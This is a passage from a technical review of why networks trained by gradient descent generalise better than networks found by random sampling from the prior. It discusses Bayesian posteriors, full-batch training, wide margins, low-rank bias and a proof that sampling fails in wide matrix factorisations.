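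The size of the cold posterior effect can also depend on the method used to approximate the posterior. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) compared seven approximations to the posterior that need little compute, on three image datasets without augmentation. Methods that approximate the posterior by a Gaussian with independent weights showed a strong cold posterior effect, while methods that train several networks and push them apart showed a weaker one. Replacing the Gaussian prior with one of three others made little difference. None of the seven methods uses a Markov chain, so the results are better evidence about the approximations than about the exact posterior, but they do show that a cold posterior effect can appear without augmentation.

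### Gaussian processes against trained networks

At infinite width, the posterior for squared error has an exact formula, so no Markov chain is needed. In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) compared the resulting Gaussian process with three kinds of trained network on CIFAR-10, using 45,000 training images. One kind was fully connected, with three layers of 2,048 units. The other two were convolutional, with eight layers of 512 channels each (a channel is one set of shared weights applied across the image). Before the output layer, one of these flattened the result into a single list, and the other averaged it over all positions in the image.

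| Architecture | Gaussian process | One trained network | Average of 64 trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 58.6% | 47.8% | 58.1% |
| Convolutional, flattened | 66.7% | 56.7% | 67.3% |
| Convolutional, averaged over positions | 78.0% | 80.3% | 84.1% |

The trained networks in this table used small steps, standard scaling of the weights and no penalty on large weights. The Gaussian process predictions are posterior means, so they benefit from averaging over infinitely many networks. Averaging 64 trained networks almost closes the gap for fully connected networks and slightly reverses it for flattened convolutional ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that single fully connected networks do worse than the Gaussian process mainly because their predictions vary from run to run. Single draws from the Gaussian process posterior would vary too, but Lee and colleagues did not report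 their accuracy.

Gradient descent has its clearest advantage in convolutional networks that average over positions, where one trained network outperforms the posterior mean. But the margin depends on how the images are prepared. After a transformation that reduces correlations between pixels, the Gaussian process reached 83.5% and a trained network 84.9%.

Training settings can also reverse the result for flattened convolutional networks. With a penalty on large weights and early stopping, a single trained network reached 67.1%, or 75.9% with a different scaling of the weights and steps. Networks stopped early need not fit all the training data. The Gaussian process also had some leeway, because Lee and colleagues used validation images to choose how closely it had to match the labels.

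Fully connected networks trained with large steps, a weight penalty and early stopping reached about 55% accuracy, but were still less accurate than the Gaussian process. Adding data augmentation to these three settings raised their accuracy to 67–69%, above the best Gaussian process result with augmentation, 62.4%.

Lee and colleagues also compared the two methods with both at infinite width. If the steps are small enough, gradient descent has its own infinite-width limit, whose predictions depend on a different kernel, the neural tangent kernel. The two limits were almost equally accurate:

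| Architecture | Posterior mean | Gradient descent limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 58.6% | 58.1% |
| Convolutional, flattened | 66.7% | 66.6% |
| Convolutional, averaged over positions | 78.0% | 77.0% |

In the infinite-width limit, gradient descent's average predictions are no better than the posterior's. Finite networks benefit from large gradient steps and weight penalties, which move them away from this limit. In *Why bigger is not always better*, Aitchison (2019) argues that infinite Bayesian networks perform worse than the best trained networks because their kernel is fixed, so their hidden layers cannot learn new features.

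Lee and colleagues, like Peleg and Hein, found that most trained networks improved steadily with width. The exception was the flattened convolutional network, which did best at an intermediate width under one scaling of its weights. At infinite width, sharing weights across image positions does not affect the predictions of this kind of network, so a very wide one may lose the benefit of its convolutional design.

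### Sampling from 2025 onwards

Sampling has become much cheaper since these experiments. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue that it now takes about as long as training, once each chain has a good starting point. They collected results on larger networks, including these:

| Network | Weights sampled | Measure | Trained | Sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | Accuracy | 90% (average of several) | 91% |
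| Vision transformer, photographs | 22 million | Accuracy | 77% (average of several) | 77% |
| Llama 3, a language model | 218 million of 8 billion | Loss on English text | 4.20 (SGD) | 4.40 |

Sampling improved accuracy by at most one percentage point, and the language model's loss on English text was higher than with SGD. Sampling improved the quality of the predicted probabilities more, and it made the language model better at recognising unfamiliar kinds of text. Sommer and Rügamer see these results as a strong case for sampling, which seems reasonable for estimating uncertainty. But the results are weak evidence about how well a single sample generalises, since the sampled results again come from averaging over samples.

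The starting points are an even bigger problem for comparing sampling with gradient descent. Researchers usually train several networks and then start a chain from each to explore its surroundings, as *Guiding Posterior Exploration with Optimizer-Derived Geometry* (2026) describes. Such a chain measures what local exploration adds to a trained network. Unless it runs long enough for its starting point to stop mattering, its samples still depend on which region the optimiser reached. *From Global to Local* (2025) proposes judging samplers by this local exploration, because nobody can guarantee that they cover the whole posterior of a large network.

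Sampling in the neighbourhood of trained networks may add little to averaging them. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) compares two samplers with averages of the trained networks they started from, on 30 tabular datasets. One sampler improved the score for predicted probabilities by up to 0.4%. For the other, an extensive search found no settings that let the chain move without making its predictions worse.

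Izmailov and colleagues' HMC runs are still the standard reference for the whole posterior of a realistic network, and *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls them the gold standard. No study at this scale appears to have repeated their comparison of single networks using samples that fit the training data as closely as trained networks do.

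## Changing the optimiser to see what it contributes

Unlike Guess and Check, gradient descent moves through weight space in small steps from a random starting point, follows the slope of the loss, usually estimates that slope from random batches, and often continues after the network fits the data. Several groups have removed or replaced one of these features while keeping the architecture the same, so that any change in test accuracy comes from the training procedure.

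### Searching without gradients

Chiang and colleagues used two search methods that don't compute gradients. Pattern search changes one weight at a time and keeps the change if the loss falls. Random greedy search tries random changes to the best network found so far and keeps any improvement. These methods could handle more training images and classes than guessing could, and the resulting networks generalised about as well as networks trained with SGD.

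Huang and colleagues trained the same image classifier with thirteen optimisers, eleven of them gradient-based. Every resulting network generalised far better than a linear model that fitted all the CIFAR-10 training images but labelled only 49% of the test images correctly. They concluded that the shape of the loss matters more than the choice of optimiser.

But a local search does not return a draw from the posterior. For example, a single weight might take any whole-number value from 1 to 100, all equally likely under the prior. If only 10 and the nine values from 91 to 99 fit the data, G&C returns one of those nine with probability 90%. But if the loss falls towards 10 from every value up to 80, and towards the group of nine from every value above 80, a search that starts at a random value and accepts only improvements ends at 10 with probability 80%. The loss at values that do not fit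 the data affects where the search ends but has no effect on G&C.

Such searches also resemble gradient descent. If a search changes the weights θ by a small vector δ, the loss L changes by about ∇L(θ)·δ. The search keeps the change only if this number is negative, so every small step it accepts points at least partly in the direction gradient descent would take. It may therefore share some of gradient descent's implicit bias.

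The success of these searches supports the claim that an optimiser can find good networks without computing gradients. The volume hypothesis is a stronger claim because it also covers networks that fit the data but cannot be reached by a downhill path from a typical starting point.

Random guessing now works on large language models too, if the guesses stay close to a pretrained model. A method called RandOpt adds Gaussian noise to a pretrained model's weights many times, keeps the altered models that do best on a task, and combines their answers by vote. *Iterative RandOpt* describes a version that trains a single model to imitate the vote and then repeats the process. OLMo-3-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, reached 92.9% this way on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. That beat two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, with the same amount of computation.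 Improved models must therefore be fairly common near the pretrained weights. But this doesn't establish how common they are under a prior that ignores pretraining, which is what matters for G&C.

### Training without random batches

Many researchers have suspected that SGD generalises well because the noise from its random batches pushes the weights away from bad solutions. *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) tested this by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 images in every step.

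Their first attempt kept the settings that work well for SGD, and accuracy dropped by 20 points. But 300 passes through the data give SGD 117,000 steps and full-batch training only 300. The researchers then changed the full-batch procedure in stages:

| Training | Steps | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer, with gradual changes in step size | 3,000 | 87.36% |
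| The same, with a cap on the gradient's length | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same, with a gradient penalty and larger steps | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Most of the original gap came from poor optimisation. With the cap on the gradient, full-batch training reached about the same training loss as SGD, but its test error was still about 6%, compared with about 4% for SGD. Because the training losses are now similar, this remaining difference is a better measure of what the random batches contribute to generalisation.

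The penalty that closed this last gap comes from a calculation about step size. Take a loss with one weight, L(θ) = aθ²/2, where a is the curvature. One step of size η multiplies θ by 1 − ηa. Covering the same distance in time with infinitely many tiny steps multiplies it by

e^(−ηa) ≈ 1 − ηa + η²a²/2,

so the single large step ends slightly closer to the minimum. Tiny steps give the same result as the large one, up to terms in η², if they descend the modified loss

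L(θ) + (η/4) · |∇L(θ)|².

A large step size therefore acts like a penalty on steep slopes. For SGD, theory gives a penalty on the average squared slope of the individual batches, which splits into two parts:

average of |∇L_B|² = |∇L|² + average of |∇L_B − ∇L|².

The last term measures how much the slope varies between batches. If one batch has a slope of 3 and another a slope of −3, the full slope is zero, but the average squared slope is 9. SGD therefore tends towards weights at which every batch has a small slope. Geiping and colleagues added this penalty to full-batch training, using fixed groups of 32 images. When they added a similar penalty to SGD, accuracy hardly changed (95.81%), as expected if SGD already has the same effect.

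Random data augmentation was the last source of randomness during training. The researchers replaced it with ten fixed altered copies of every image. Full-batch training then reached 95.11% accuracy, and SGD on the same enlarged dataset reached 95.20%. Without the altered copies, full-batch training reached 89.17%. SGD reached 84.32% with its usual settings and 90.07% after retuning, so the settings mattered more here than whether training used small batches or the full dataset.

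The result is probably not peculiar to ResNet-18, since three other networks reached similar accuracies and a fourth reached a slightly lower one. These image classifiers can generalise well without the noise from random batches. But full-batch training is still gradient descent, and here it needed an explicit penalty to match SGD, so the result gives no reason to expect a draw from the posterior to do as well.

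### Step size and flat minima

Step size also limits which minima gradient descent can settle in. In the example above, each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηa. The distance shrinks only if

a < 2/η.

With a step size of 0.1, the curvature must be below 20. At a curvature of 25, the multiplier is −1.5, so the weight jumps to the other side of the minimum and lands 50% further away. G&C is as likely to return a network at such a sharp minimum as any other fitting network with the same prior density, but gradient descent with this step size cannot stay there.

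Researchers call the limit 2/η the edge of stability. Full-batch training often runs close to it, which is why Geiping and colleagues saw the loss jump and then recover. Capping the gradient made these jumps manageable.

How much this preference for flat minima helps depends on the data. In *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2026) studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained with the curvature below the limit. For inputs in a mixture of low-dimensional balls, they proved error bounds that depend on the dimension of the balls rather than the larger number of input coordinates. But flatness alone is an unreliable guide. Experiments in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* showed that better networks can lie in smaller basins.

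### Bad networks near the path of training

Gradient descent might avoid bad networks because none lie near its path. Huang and colleagues tested this on a swiss roll, a set of points in a plane whose two classes wind around each other. They trained a network with SGD and saved its weights after every tenth pass through the data. They then started a second search from each saved set of weights, adding the same reward for wrong answers that they had used on house numbers.

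The second search found a badly generalising fit close to every saved point. Ordinary training therefore passes near bad networks all along its route but doesn't end at one. Huang and colleagues' map of these networks reduces weight space to two dimensions, which distorts distances, so it can't show exactly how close they are. The search also needed the extra objective to find them, so we can't tell from it what share of the fitting volume they occupy.

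Huang and colleagues then varied the proportion of examples that rewarded wrong answers to get networks with a range of test accuracies, and measured the basin around each network along 3,000 random directions. On images of house numbers, they estimated that the basins of good networks had at least 10,000 orders of magnitude more volume than those of bad ones. This difference is less extreme than it sounds, because in a network with 270,000 weights, making a basin 9% wider in every direction multiplies its volume by about 10 to the power of 10,000. Scherlis and Belrose's later work on this kind of estimate suggests the exact figure is unreliable.

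The bad networks also had different decision boundaries. On the swiss roll, many training points were in small, isolated regions of their own class, almost touching the boundary. A small change in the weights moves the boundary slightly, which is enough to mislabel such points. If the boundary is far from the training points, the same change doesn't mislabel them, which connects flat minima with wide margins.

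### Wide margins

Peleg and Hein cite a 2018 proof by Soudry and colleagues that SGD on linearly separable data converges to the linear classifier with the largest margin, meaning the one whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training point.

An example with two points shows how this happens. A classifier g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ must give a positive output at (1, 0) and a negative one at (0, −2). Any classifier with positive w₁ and w₂ does so. Take the exponential loss, which behaves like the usual classification loss once the outputs are far from zero:

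L = e^(−w₁) + e^(−2w₂).

If both weights start at zero and the steps are very small, gradient descent has the exact solution

w₁ = ln(1 + t), w₂ = ½ · ln(1 + 4t),

where t is the total length of training, or step size times number of steps.

| t | w₁ | w₂ | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 4.15 | 0.86 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 7.60 | 0.88 |
| Limit | | | 0.89 |

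The classifier labels both points correctly almost immediately, but its margin keeps growing. At first w₂ grows faster, because the point (0, −2) has the larger input. That point's loss then shrinks faster, so the other point comes to contribute most of the gradient. In the limit w₁ is twice w₂, and the boundary is equally far from both points.

G&C has no such tendency. With a Gaussian prior that treats both weights alike, a sampled classifier is equally likely to have any direction in which both weights are positive. The average margin over these directions is 0.49, little more than half the largest possible margin.

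The same mechanism probably explains part of the improvement when Peleg and Hein ran SGD from networks that G&C had already accepted.

A preference for wide margins can also do harm. Huang and colleagues built a dataset of red and blue rings separable by a circle. When they left a wide gap between the inner rings, the trained networks learned the circle. When they narrowed the gap, the learned boundary curved away from the more numerous blue points and isolated red points one by one, which kept it further from most of the data but missed the simple pattern.

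More generally, Madhow and Wang point out that theorists have proved preferences for wide margins, low rank or flat minima for particular combinations of optimiser and loss, yet networks generalise well with many such combinations. The margin argument, for instance, needs a loss that keeps falling as the outputs grow, so it does not apply to squared error, which penalises outputs that overshoot their targets. This is a good reason to doubt that wide margins explain all of generalisation, although they may still explain much of the gap between SGD and sampling in a given experiment.

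### Low rank from small starting weights

Theorists have found another preference in models that write a matrix as a product of other matrices. Suppose a table has two rows and two columns, and three of its four entries are known:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | ? |

Any number in the last cell fits the data. The simplest table has rank one, meaning each row is a multiple of the other, so that cell must be 1.

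If gradient descent adjusts the four entries directly, the missing one never changes, because the loss does not depend on it. The outcome changes if the table is a product AB of two 2 × 2 matrices and training starts with very small weights. The entries then share weights, so fitting the known entries also changes the missing one.

One part of the product shows why the result has low rank. Let a and b be a matching pair of weights, with a = b, whose product s = ab should reach a target σ. Minimising (s − σ)²/2 in very small steps gives

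rate of change of s = 2s(σ − s).

When s is tiny, it grows roughly as e^(2σt), so components with larger targets grow much faster. In the table above, the known entries initially pull the product along two components with strengths of about 1.62 and 0.62. If both start at one millionth, then by the time the stronger one has grown a millionfold, the weaker one has grown only about 200-fold, to 0.0002. The stronger component then adjusts until it fits the three known entries almost alone. A single component produces a rank-one table, so the missing entry ends up close to 1.

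This depends on small starting weights. If the weights start large, both components are already present and the stronger one doesn't have time to outgrow the weaker one. G&C has no growth phase at any scale, so it favours low rank only as much as the prior does. Alexander and colleagues compare sampling with an existing guarantee for gradient descent in matrix sensing, a larger problem of this kind.

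### Rare dense regions

Statistical physicists have a different account of how training can reach networks that random sampling almost never returns. They count how many other fitting networks lie close to a given one. Some fitting networks are isolated, while others lie in dense regions where many small changes to the weights preserve the fit.

A single unit with five weights, each −1 or 1, shows why a dense region can help. Each input is also five numbers, each −1 or 1, and its label is the sign of the weighted sum. Suppose the only training example has a positive label. A weight setting fits if it matches that example's input in at least three of the five places, which 16 settings do.

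Suppose each of the 16 is equally likely to be the correct one. Two settings that differ in one or two weights give the same label to 20 of the 32 possible inputs, and two that differ in three or four agree on only 12. The setting identical to the training input is within two changes of all 15 others, so its expected accuracy is

(32 + 15 · 20) / (16 · 32) ≈ 65%.

Each of the other settings is within two changes of only nine, which gives

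(32 + 9 · 20 + 6 · 12) / (16 · 32) ≈ 55%.

G&C picks all 16 equally often and averages 56%. The central setting does better because it is close to more of the possible right answers, much as an average of many networks does better than a typical one of those networks.

The contrast is far greater in large units of this kind. Baldassi, Zecchina and colleagues reported in 2015 that when such a unit has to learn random patterns, the vast majority of the settings that fit are isolated. They also found rare regions where many such settings lie close together. Simple learning algorithms reached these regions, and the settings there generalised better than typical ones.

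If larger networks behave the same way, a well-trained network can lie in a wide basin and still be very unusual among all the networks that fit. Huang and colleagues' basin measurements cannot test this, because Huang and colleagues compared normally trained networks with deliberately bad ones rather than sampled ones. Pakman and colleagues' results on binary networks come closer to a test, because the trained networks were far more accurate than nearly all the networks that fit. The physicists' account predicts this kind of gap, but Pakman and colleagues did not count the fitting networks around each trained one, so other biases of gradient descent could also have produced it.

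## A proof that sampling fails in wide matrix factorisations

In experiments, extra width usually made gradient descent more accurate but helped random sampling little or not at all. Experiments can't establish what happens as width grows without limit. Alexander and colleagues answer that question for matrix factorisation, a model simple enough to allow a proof. In this model, very wide networks found by Guess and Check (G&C) do no better on unseen data than networks drawn at random without using the training data, while an earlier theorem guarantees that gradient descent succeeds. As far as Alexander and colleagues know, this is the first canonical case in which G&C is provably worse than gradient descent. They also prove that extra depth helps G&C.

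### Recovering a matrix from a few measurements

The learning problem is low-rank matrix sensing. The learner has to reconstruct an unknown matrix W*, which is a table of numbers, from n measurements. Each measurement multiplies the entries of W* by the matching entries of a known matrix Aᵢ and adds up the results:

yᵢ = ⟨Aᵢ, W*⟩.

If Aᵢ contains a single 1 and is zero elsewhere, the measurement reveals one entry. This special case is matrix completion, which people use to predict how viewers would rate films they haven't rated.

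With fewer measurements than entries, infinitely many matrices fit the data, so W* can be reconstructed only because it has low rank. A 5 by 5 matrix has 25 entries, but a rank-one matrix of that size is a column of five numbers multiplied by a row of five. Only nine of those ten numbers are free, because doubling the column and halving the row gives the same matrix.

The model is a product of d matrices, which makes it a network of depth d:

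W = W_d φ(W_{d−1} φ( … φ(W₁) … )).

The inner dimension k is the width, and φ is each unit's activation function. Column j of W is the network's output when input j is 1 and all other inputs are 0. If φ is the identity, the model is an ordinary matrix product, or matrix factorisation. A linear factorisation with two layers and a width of 100 uses 1,000 weights to express a 5 by 5 matrix. A width of five is already enough to express every such matrix, so the extra width changes only how often random weights produce each one.

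Alexander and colleagues use two losses. The training loss is the mean squared error on the measurements:

L_train = average over i of (⟨Aᵢ, W⟩ − yᵢ)².

For the generalisation loss, take matrices Bⱼ of length one that are perpendicular to each other and to every Aᵢ, meaning that ⟨Bⱼ, Aᵢ⟩ = 0, and that cover all the remaining directions. Then

L_gen = average over j of (⟨Bⱼ, W⟩ − ⟨Bⱼ, W*⟩)².

With 15 independent measurements of a 5 by 5 matrix, ten directions remain. The generalisation loss therefore covers only what the measurements leave open.

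### The effect of width

The first theorem applies to anti-symmetric activations, for which φ(−z) = −φ(z). The identity and tanh both qualify. The prior uses Kaiming scaling, and the depth, the measurements and the two loss thresholds stay fixed while the width k grows. For Gaussian weights, the theorem gives

P(L_gen < ε_gen | L_train < ε_train) = P(L_gen < ε_gen) + O(1/√k).

The left side is the probability that a network found by G&C generalises well. The first term on the right is the same probability for a single draw from the prior, not checked against the data. The difference between these probabilities shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k, so in the limit, checking networks against the data does not make them more likely to generalise well.

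The proof relies on the Gaussian process limit, in which the entries of W become jointly Gaussian as k grows. Each entry is a sum over the units in the last hidden layer, and each unit contributes its activity for one input multiplied by its outgoing weight to one output.

These Gaussian entries are also independent. Entries in different rows involve different outgoing weights, which are independent and have mean zero, so the entries have zero covariance. Entries in the same row share outgoing weights but belong to different inputs, and their covariance is proportional to the average of φ(u)φ(u′), where u and u′ are the signals that a hidden unit receives for the two inputs.

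In the first layer, u and u′ are two separate weights, so the average splits into a product:

average of φ(u)φ(u′) = (average of φ(u)) · (average of φ(u′)) = 0.

Each factor is zero because positive and negative signals are equally likely and φ maps them to opposite values. The same argument applies at each layer of a deeper network, because jointly Gaussian numbers with zero covariance are independent.

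All entries of W therefore become independent Gaussians with the same variance s². For a measured direction A and an unmeasured direction B,

covariance of ⟨A, W⟩ and ⟨B, W⟩ = s² · ⟨A, B⟩ = 0.

These two numbers are again jointly Gaussian, so they are independent. The training loss depends only on measured directions and the generalisation loss only on unmeasured ones, so conditioning on a low training loss does not change the distribution of the generalisation loss. At finite width the entries are only approximately Gaussian, and the error in that approximation gives the 1/√k.

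The argument fails for ReLU units because their outputs are never negative and average above zero, which keeps entries in the same row correlated. With one hidden layer and Gaussian weights, the correlation is 1/π, or about 0.32, even at infinite width. An observed entry therefore gives some information about the others in its row. Researchers such as Madhow and Wang have also proved positive guarantees for sampling ReLU networks.

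The result also depends on the inputs. In matrix factorisation, every input has a single 1 in a different place, so all the inputs are perpendicular and the architecture does not favour similar outputs for any two of them. Photographs of the same digit overlap a great deal, so even an infinitely wide random network gives them correlated outputs. This may be why Peleg and Hein's sampled image classifiers stayed well above chance as they became wider. The theorem describes a model whose architectural bias disappears at infinite width, which does not happen with every architecture.

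### A two-by-two example

Suppose every entry of a 2 by 2 matrix is 1/2, and the learner sees all of them except the one at the bottom right:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Row 2 | 1/2 | ? |

If the matrix has rank one, the missing entry must be 1/2.

Now use G&C with a linear network of depth two, W = W₂W₁, whose weights have variance 1 before Kaiming scaling. The first matrix has two inputs, so its weights have variance 1/2 after scaling. The second has k inputs, so its weights have variance 1/k. Each entry of the product is a sum of k terms, and its variance is

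k · (1/k) · (1/2) = 1/2.

At infinite width the entries are independent. G&C therefore draws the missing one from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/2, whatever the other three are. Its expected squared error is

(1/2 − 0)² + 1/2 = 0.75,

exactly as if there were no data. Only about 9% of sampled networks put the missing entry between 0.4 and 0.6. Averaging many sampled networks would give the answer 0, with a squared error of 0.25. The other 0.5 comes from the variation between single draws.

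The same example shows how the information disappears as width grows. Let r₁ and r₂ be the two rows of W₂. If these rows are known, the missing entry is Gaussian with mean

(r₁·r₂ / r₁·r₁) × (the entry above it).

The top entry can therefore affect the prediction only through the overlap r₁·r₂. At width one, each row is a single number, and the first column of the product implies that the two numbers are equal. The mean is then 1/2, the variance is zero, and G&C is always right. At large width k, r₁·r₁ is close to 1, while r₁·r₂ is a sum of k random terms that mostly cancel, so its typical size is only 1/√k. The top entry therefore barely helps predict the bottom one.

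Working out the first correction for large k, with an exact fit to the three known entries, gives an expected squared error of about

0.75 · (1 − 1/k).

At a width of 100, the three known entries reduce the expected error by only about 1%.

### The guarantee for gradient descent

The theorem about G&C needs a matching result for gradient descent before it can establish a gap. Alexander and colleagues take this result from Soltanolkotabi, Stöger and Xie (2023), in *Implicit Balancing and Regularization*. It covers linear networks of depth two whose measurements have the restricted isometry property. This means that for every matrix M up to a given rank,

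(1 − δ) · ‖M‖² ≤ sum over i of ⟨Aᵢ, M⟩² ≤ (1 + δ) · ‖M‖²,

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M and δ is a small constant. In other words, the measurements roughly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix.

If this property holds up to rank 2r, only one matrix of rank r can fit the data exactly. The difference between any two such matrices has rank at most 2r, and every measurement of it is zero, so the left inequality forces the difference to be zero. The learner still has to find that matrix among infinitely many fitting matrices of higher rank.

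Soltanolkotabi and colleagues prove that gradient descent can do so if it starts from very small random weights. They require the property up to rank 2r + 1, with a small enough δ. With starting weights of typical size α and a small enough step size, gradient descent then reaches, with high probability, a product whose relative error is at most a constant times

α^(3/5) / (largest singular value of W*)^(3/10).

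The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches space along its main directions, and its rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. Making the starting weights a thousand times smaller reduces this bound about 63-fold, so small enough starting weights make the error as small as one likes.

The proof has to show both that the product stays close to low rank during training and that the two factors stay roughly balanced in size. The imbalance stays tiny throughout when the learner sees the whole matrix, but with partial measurements it grows at first and then settles at a small value, which makes balance harder to prove.

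The guarantee holds at any width k of at least r. The number of random Gaussian measurements required grows with r² and with the sum of the matrix's two side lengths, but not with k. Wider networks need smaller starting weights, as the largest permitted α shrinks faster than 1/k⁵. For a fixed problem, gradient descent can therefore recover the matrix at any such width if α is small enough, while G&C returns to the level of the prior as the width grows.

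This guarantee does not cover the 2 by 2 example, because the measurements there fail the restricted isometry property. The matrix with a 1 at the bottom right and zeros elsewhere has rank one and size one, but all three measurements of it are zero. Gradient descent from tiny weights does find the rank-one answer in simple cases like the 2 by 2 example, but matrix completion in general is less predictable. *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion* (2024) found in experiments that the solutions gradient descent favours depend on how the observed entries connect with one another.

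A preference for low rank can also lead to absurd predictions. If the known entries of a two-by-two matrix are 1, 1 and 0, with the 0 diagonally opposite the missing entry, no value makes the rank exactly one, but the larger the missing entry, the closer the matrix is to rank one. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (2020) proves that in some completion problems, with probability at least one half, gradient descent makes every measure of the matrix's size grow towards infinity while its rank effectively falls to the minimum. Gradient descent generalises well in matrix sensing because the problem assumes that the true matrix has low rank.

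### How much depends on the starting weights

The proved gap is between G&C under a Kaiming-scaled prior and gradient descent started from much smaller weights. Peleg and Hein found that the starting scale could create or remove a gap in image classifiers, so the gap here might change if gradient descent started from the G&C prior.

In the linear network of depth two, let E be the matrix of slopes of the loss with respect to the entries of the product W. One small gradient step of size η changes W by about

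−η · (W₂W₂ᵀE + E W₁ᵀW₁),

where ᵀ swaps the rows and columns of a matrix. In the 2 by 2 example, E is zero at the bottom right, because the loss does not depend on the missing entry. That entry can change only if W₂W₂ᵀ or W₁ᵀW₁ mixes the rows or columns of E.

In a very wide network under Kaiming scaling, neither gradient descent nor G&C generalises. Long random rows are nearly perpendicular, so both matrices are nearly multiples of the identity, and they hardly change during training because each weight needs to move only slightly. Every step then changes W by a multiple of E, and the missing entry keeps its random starting value, which is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/2. The expected squared error is therefore again 0.75. At infinite width, gradient descent with small steps from this prior does no better than G&C.

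Starting from tiny weights changes this, because the weights must grow a lot to fit the data. As they grow, they align with the measurements, and W₂W₂ᵀ and W₁ᵀW₁ begin to mix rows and columns. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues describe the same contrast in neural networks, where the hidden layers learn features if the starting weights are small, but those features barely change if the starting weights are large. So in this model, the advantage over sampling comes from combining gradient descent with small starting weights.

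Reducing the scale of G&C's prior does not close the gap at infinite width. The entries remain independent, and the missing entry comes from a narrower Gaussian around 0. The expected squared error falls from 0.75 towards 0.25, the error of always predicting 0. At a fixed finite width, the entries are not independent, and the scale of the prior can matter more.

### Why depth helps sampling

The second theorem concerns linear networks and a true matrix of rank one. Its normalised prior draws Gaussian weights and rescales their product to a fixed overall size. As the depth d grows, the probability that a network that fits the data generalises badly shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by d.

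The reason is that long products of random matrices come close to rank one. A 2 by 2 matrix turns a circle into an ellipse, and its singular values are the lengths of the ellipse's two half-axes. A rank-one matrix flattens the circle into a line segment. If several random matrices have already produced a long, thin ellipse, the next matrix sends a unit vector along the long axis to a random vector, whose length is the factor by which the axis grows or shrinks. The factor for the ellipse's thickness is the length of only the part of a second random vector that is perpendicular to the first. Because this part is a single component, it is usually shorter than the whole first vector, so the ellipse usually gets thinner relative to its length with each layer.

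Hanin and Paouris (2020), in *Non-asymptotic Results for Singular Values of Gaussian Matrix Products*, give a formula for these average growth rates. Applying it to the ratio of the two largest singular values gives:

| Width | Average growth of the ratio per layer | Layers for a ratio of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | × 2 | 10 |
| 5 | × 1.15 | about 50 |
| 100 | × 1.005 | about 1,400 |

The formula also shows why the prior needs normalising. At width two, the largest singular value shrinks by a quarter per layer on average, so after 50 layers the product is typically less than a millionth of its original size. Without normalisation, it would almost never fit a matrix with ordinary entries.

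Closeness to rank one leads to good generalisation by a simple inequality. If the measurements can tell rank-one matrices apart, as restricted isometry ensures, then a product that is nearly rank one and fits the data closely must be close to W*. A fitting product that generalises badly is therefore not close to rank one, so

P(generalises badly | fits) ≤ P(not close to rank one) / P(fits).

As depth grows, the numerator goes to zero but the denominator does not. A long normalised product is roughly a random rank-one matrix of fixed size, and because Gaussian weights have no preferred direction, it has a fixed positive chance of being close to W*.

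The 2 by 2 example shows the effect of depth. The squares of its four entries add up to 1. If the prior allows only products whose squared entries also add up to 1, the three known entries leave two possibilities for the fourth, 1/2 and −1/2. In a wide, shallow network both are equally likely, so G&C is wrong half the time. But with −1/2 the two singular values are equal, which almost never happens in a product of many 2 by 2 Gaussian matrices. A deep network of width two therefore nearly always returns 1/2.

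The 1/d rate may well be pessimistic. Hanin and Paouris prove bounds which imply that, at fixed width, the probability of the product being far from rank one shrinks exponentially with depth.

The same mechanism suggests that depth would hurt with other targets. If the two largest singular values of W* are equal, a product whose largest singular value is 1,000 times its second largest can't be close to W*. Depth helps here because it concentrates the prior on the kind of matrix the problem happens to require. Peleg and Hein's sampled image classifiers got worse with depth, which is compatible with the theorem if very deep random networks are a poor match for images.

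### Experiments with small matrices

Alexander and colleagues tested both predictions on 5 by 5 matrices with 15 measurements, running each experiment eight times. As width grew, the networks found by G&C generalised worse, until they were no better than networks drawn from the prior without using the data. Gradient descent from small weights continued to generalise well. As depth grew, the networks found by G&C generalised better.

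The matrices were tiny because guessing takes so much computation. Even with 100 million to a billion draws, the experiments can test G&C only with a fairly loose definition of fitting and on matrices far smaller than those for which the gradient descent guarantee is most useful. That guarantee also has unspecified constants, so it isn't clear whether 15 measurements are enough for it to apply.

The main width theorem has a related limitation, because it keeps the training threshold fixed while the width grows. G&C's chance of generalising is the probability of both fitting and generalising, divided by the probability p of fitting. If the Gaussian approximation at width k is off by about 1/√k in the numerator, the ratio is off by about 1/(p√k). If p is one in a million, this estimate is uninformative until the width is well above 10¹². A stricter threshold lowers p and so requires an even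 larger width.

But sampling can fail at much smaller widths than this estimate suggests. In the 2 by 2 example, the benefit of the data had almost disappeared at a width of 100, even with an exact fit. The experiments also show the decline at widths that a computer can handle. Alexander and colleagues prove a further result that applies at any training threshold, so the fixed threshold limits one theorem but is probably not why sampling fails.

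The theorems' different priors are a more serious obstacle to combining them. The width theorem uses Kaiming scaling without normalising the product, while the depth theorem fixes the product's size. In the 2 by 2 example, fixing the size alone narrowed the missing entry to two values. Neither theorem covers a network that becomes wider and deeper at the same time.

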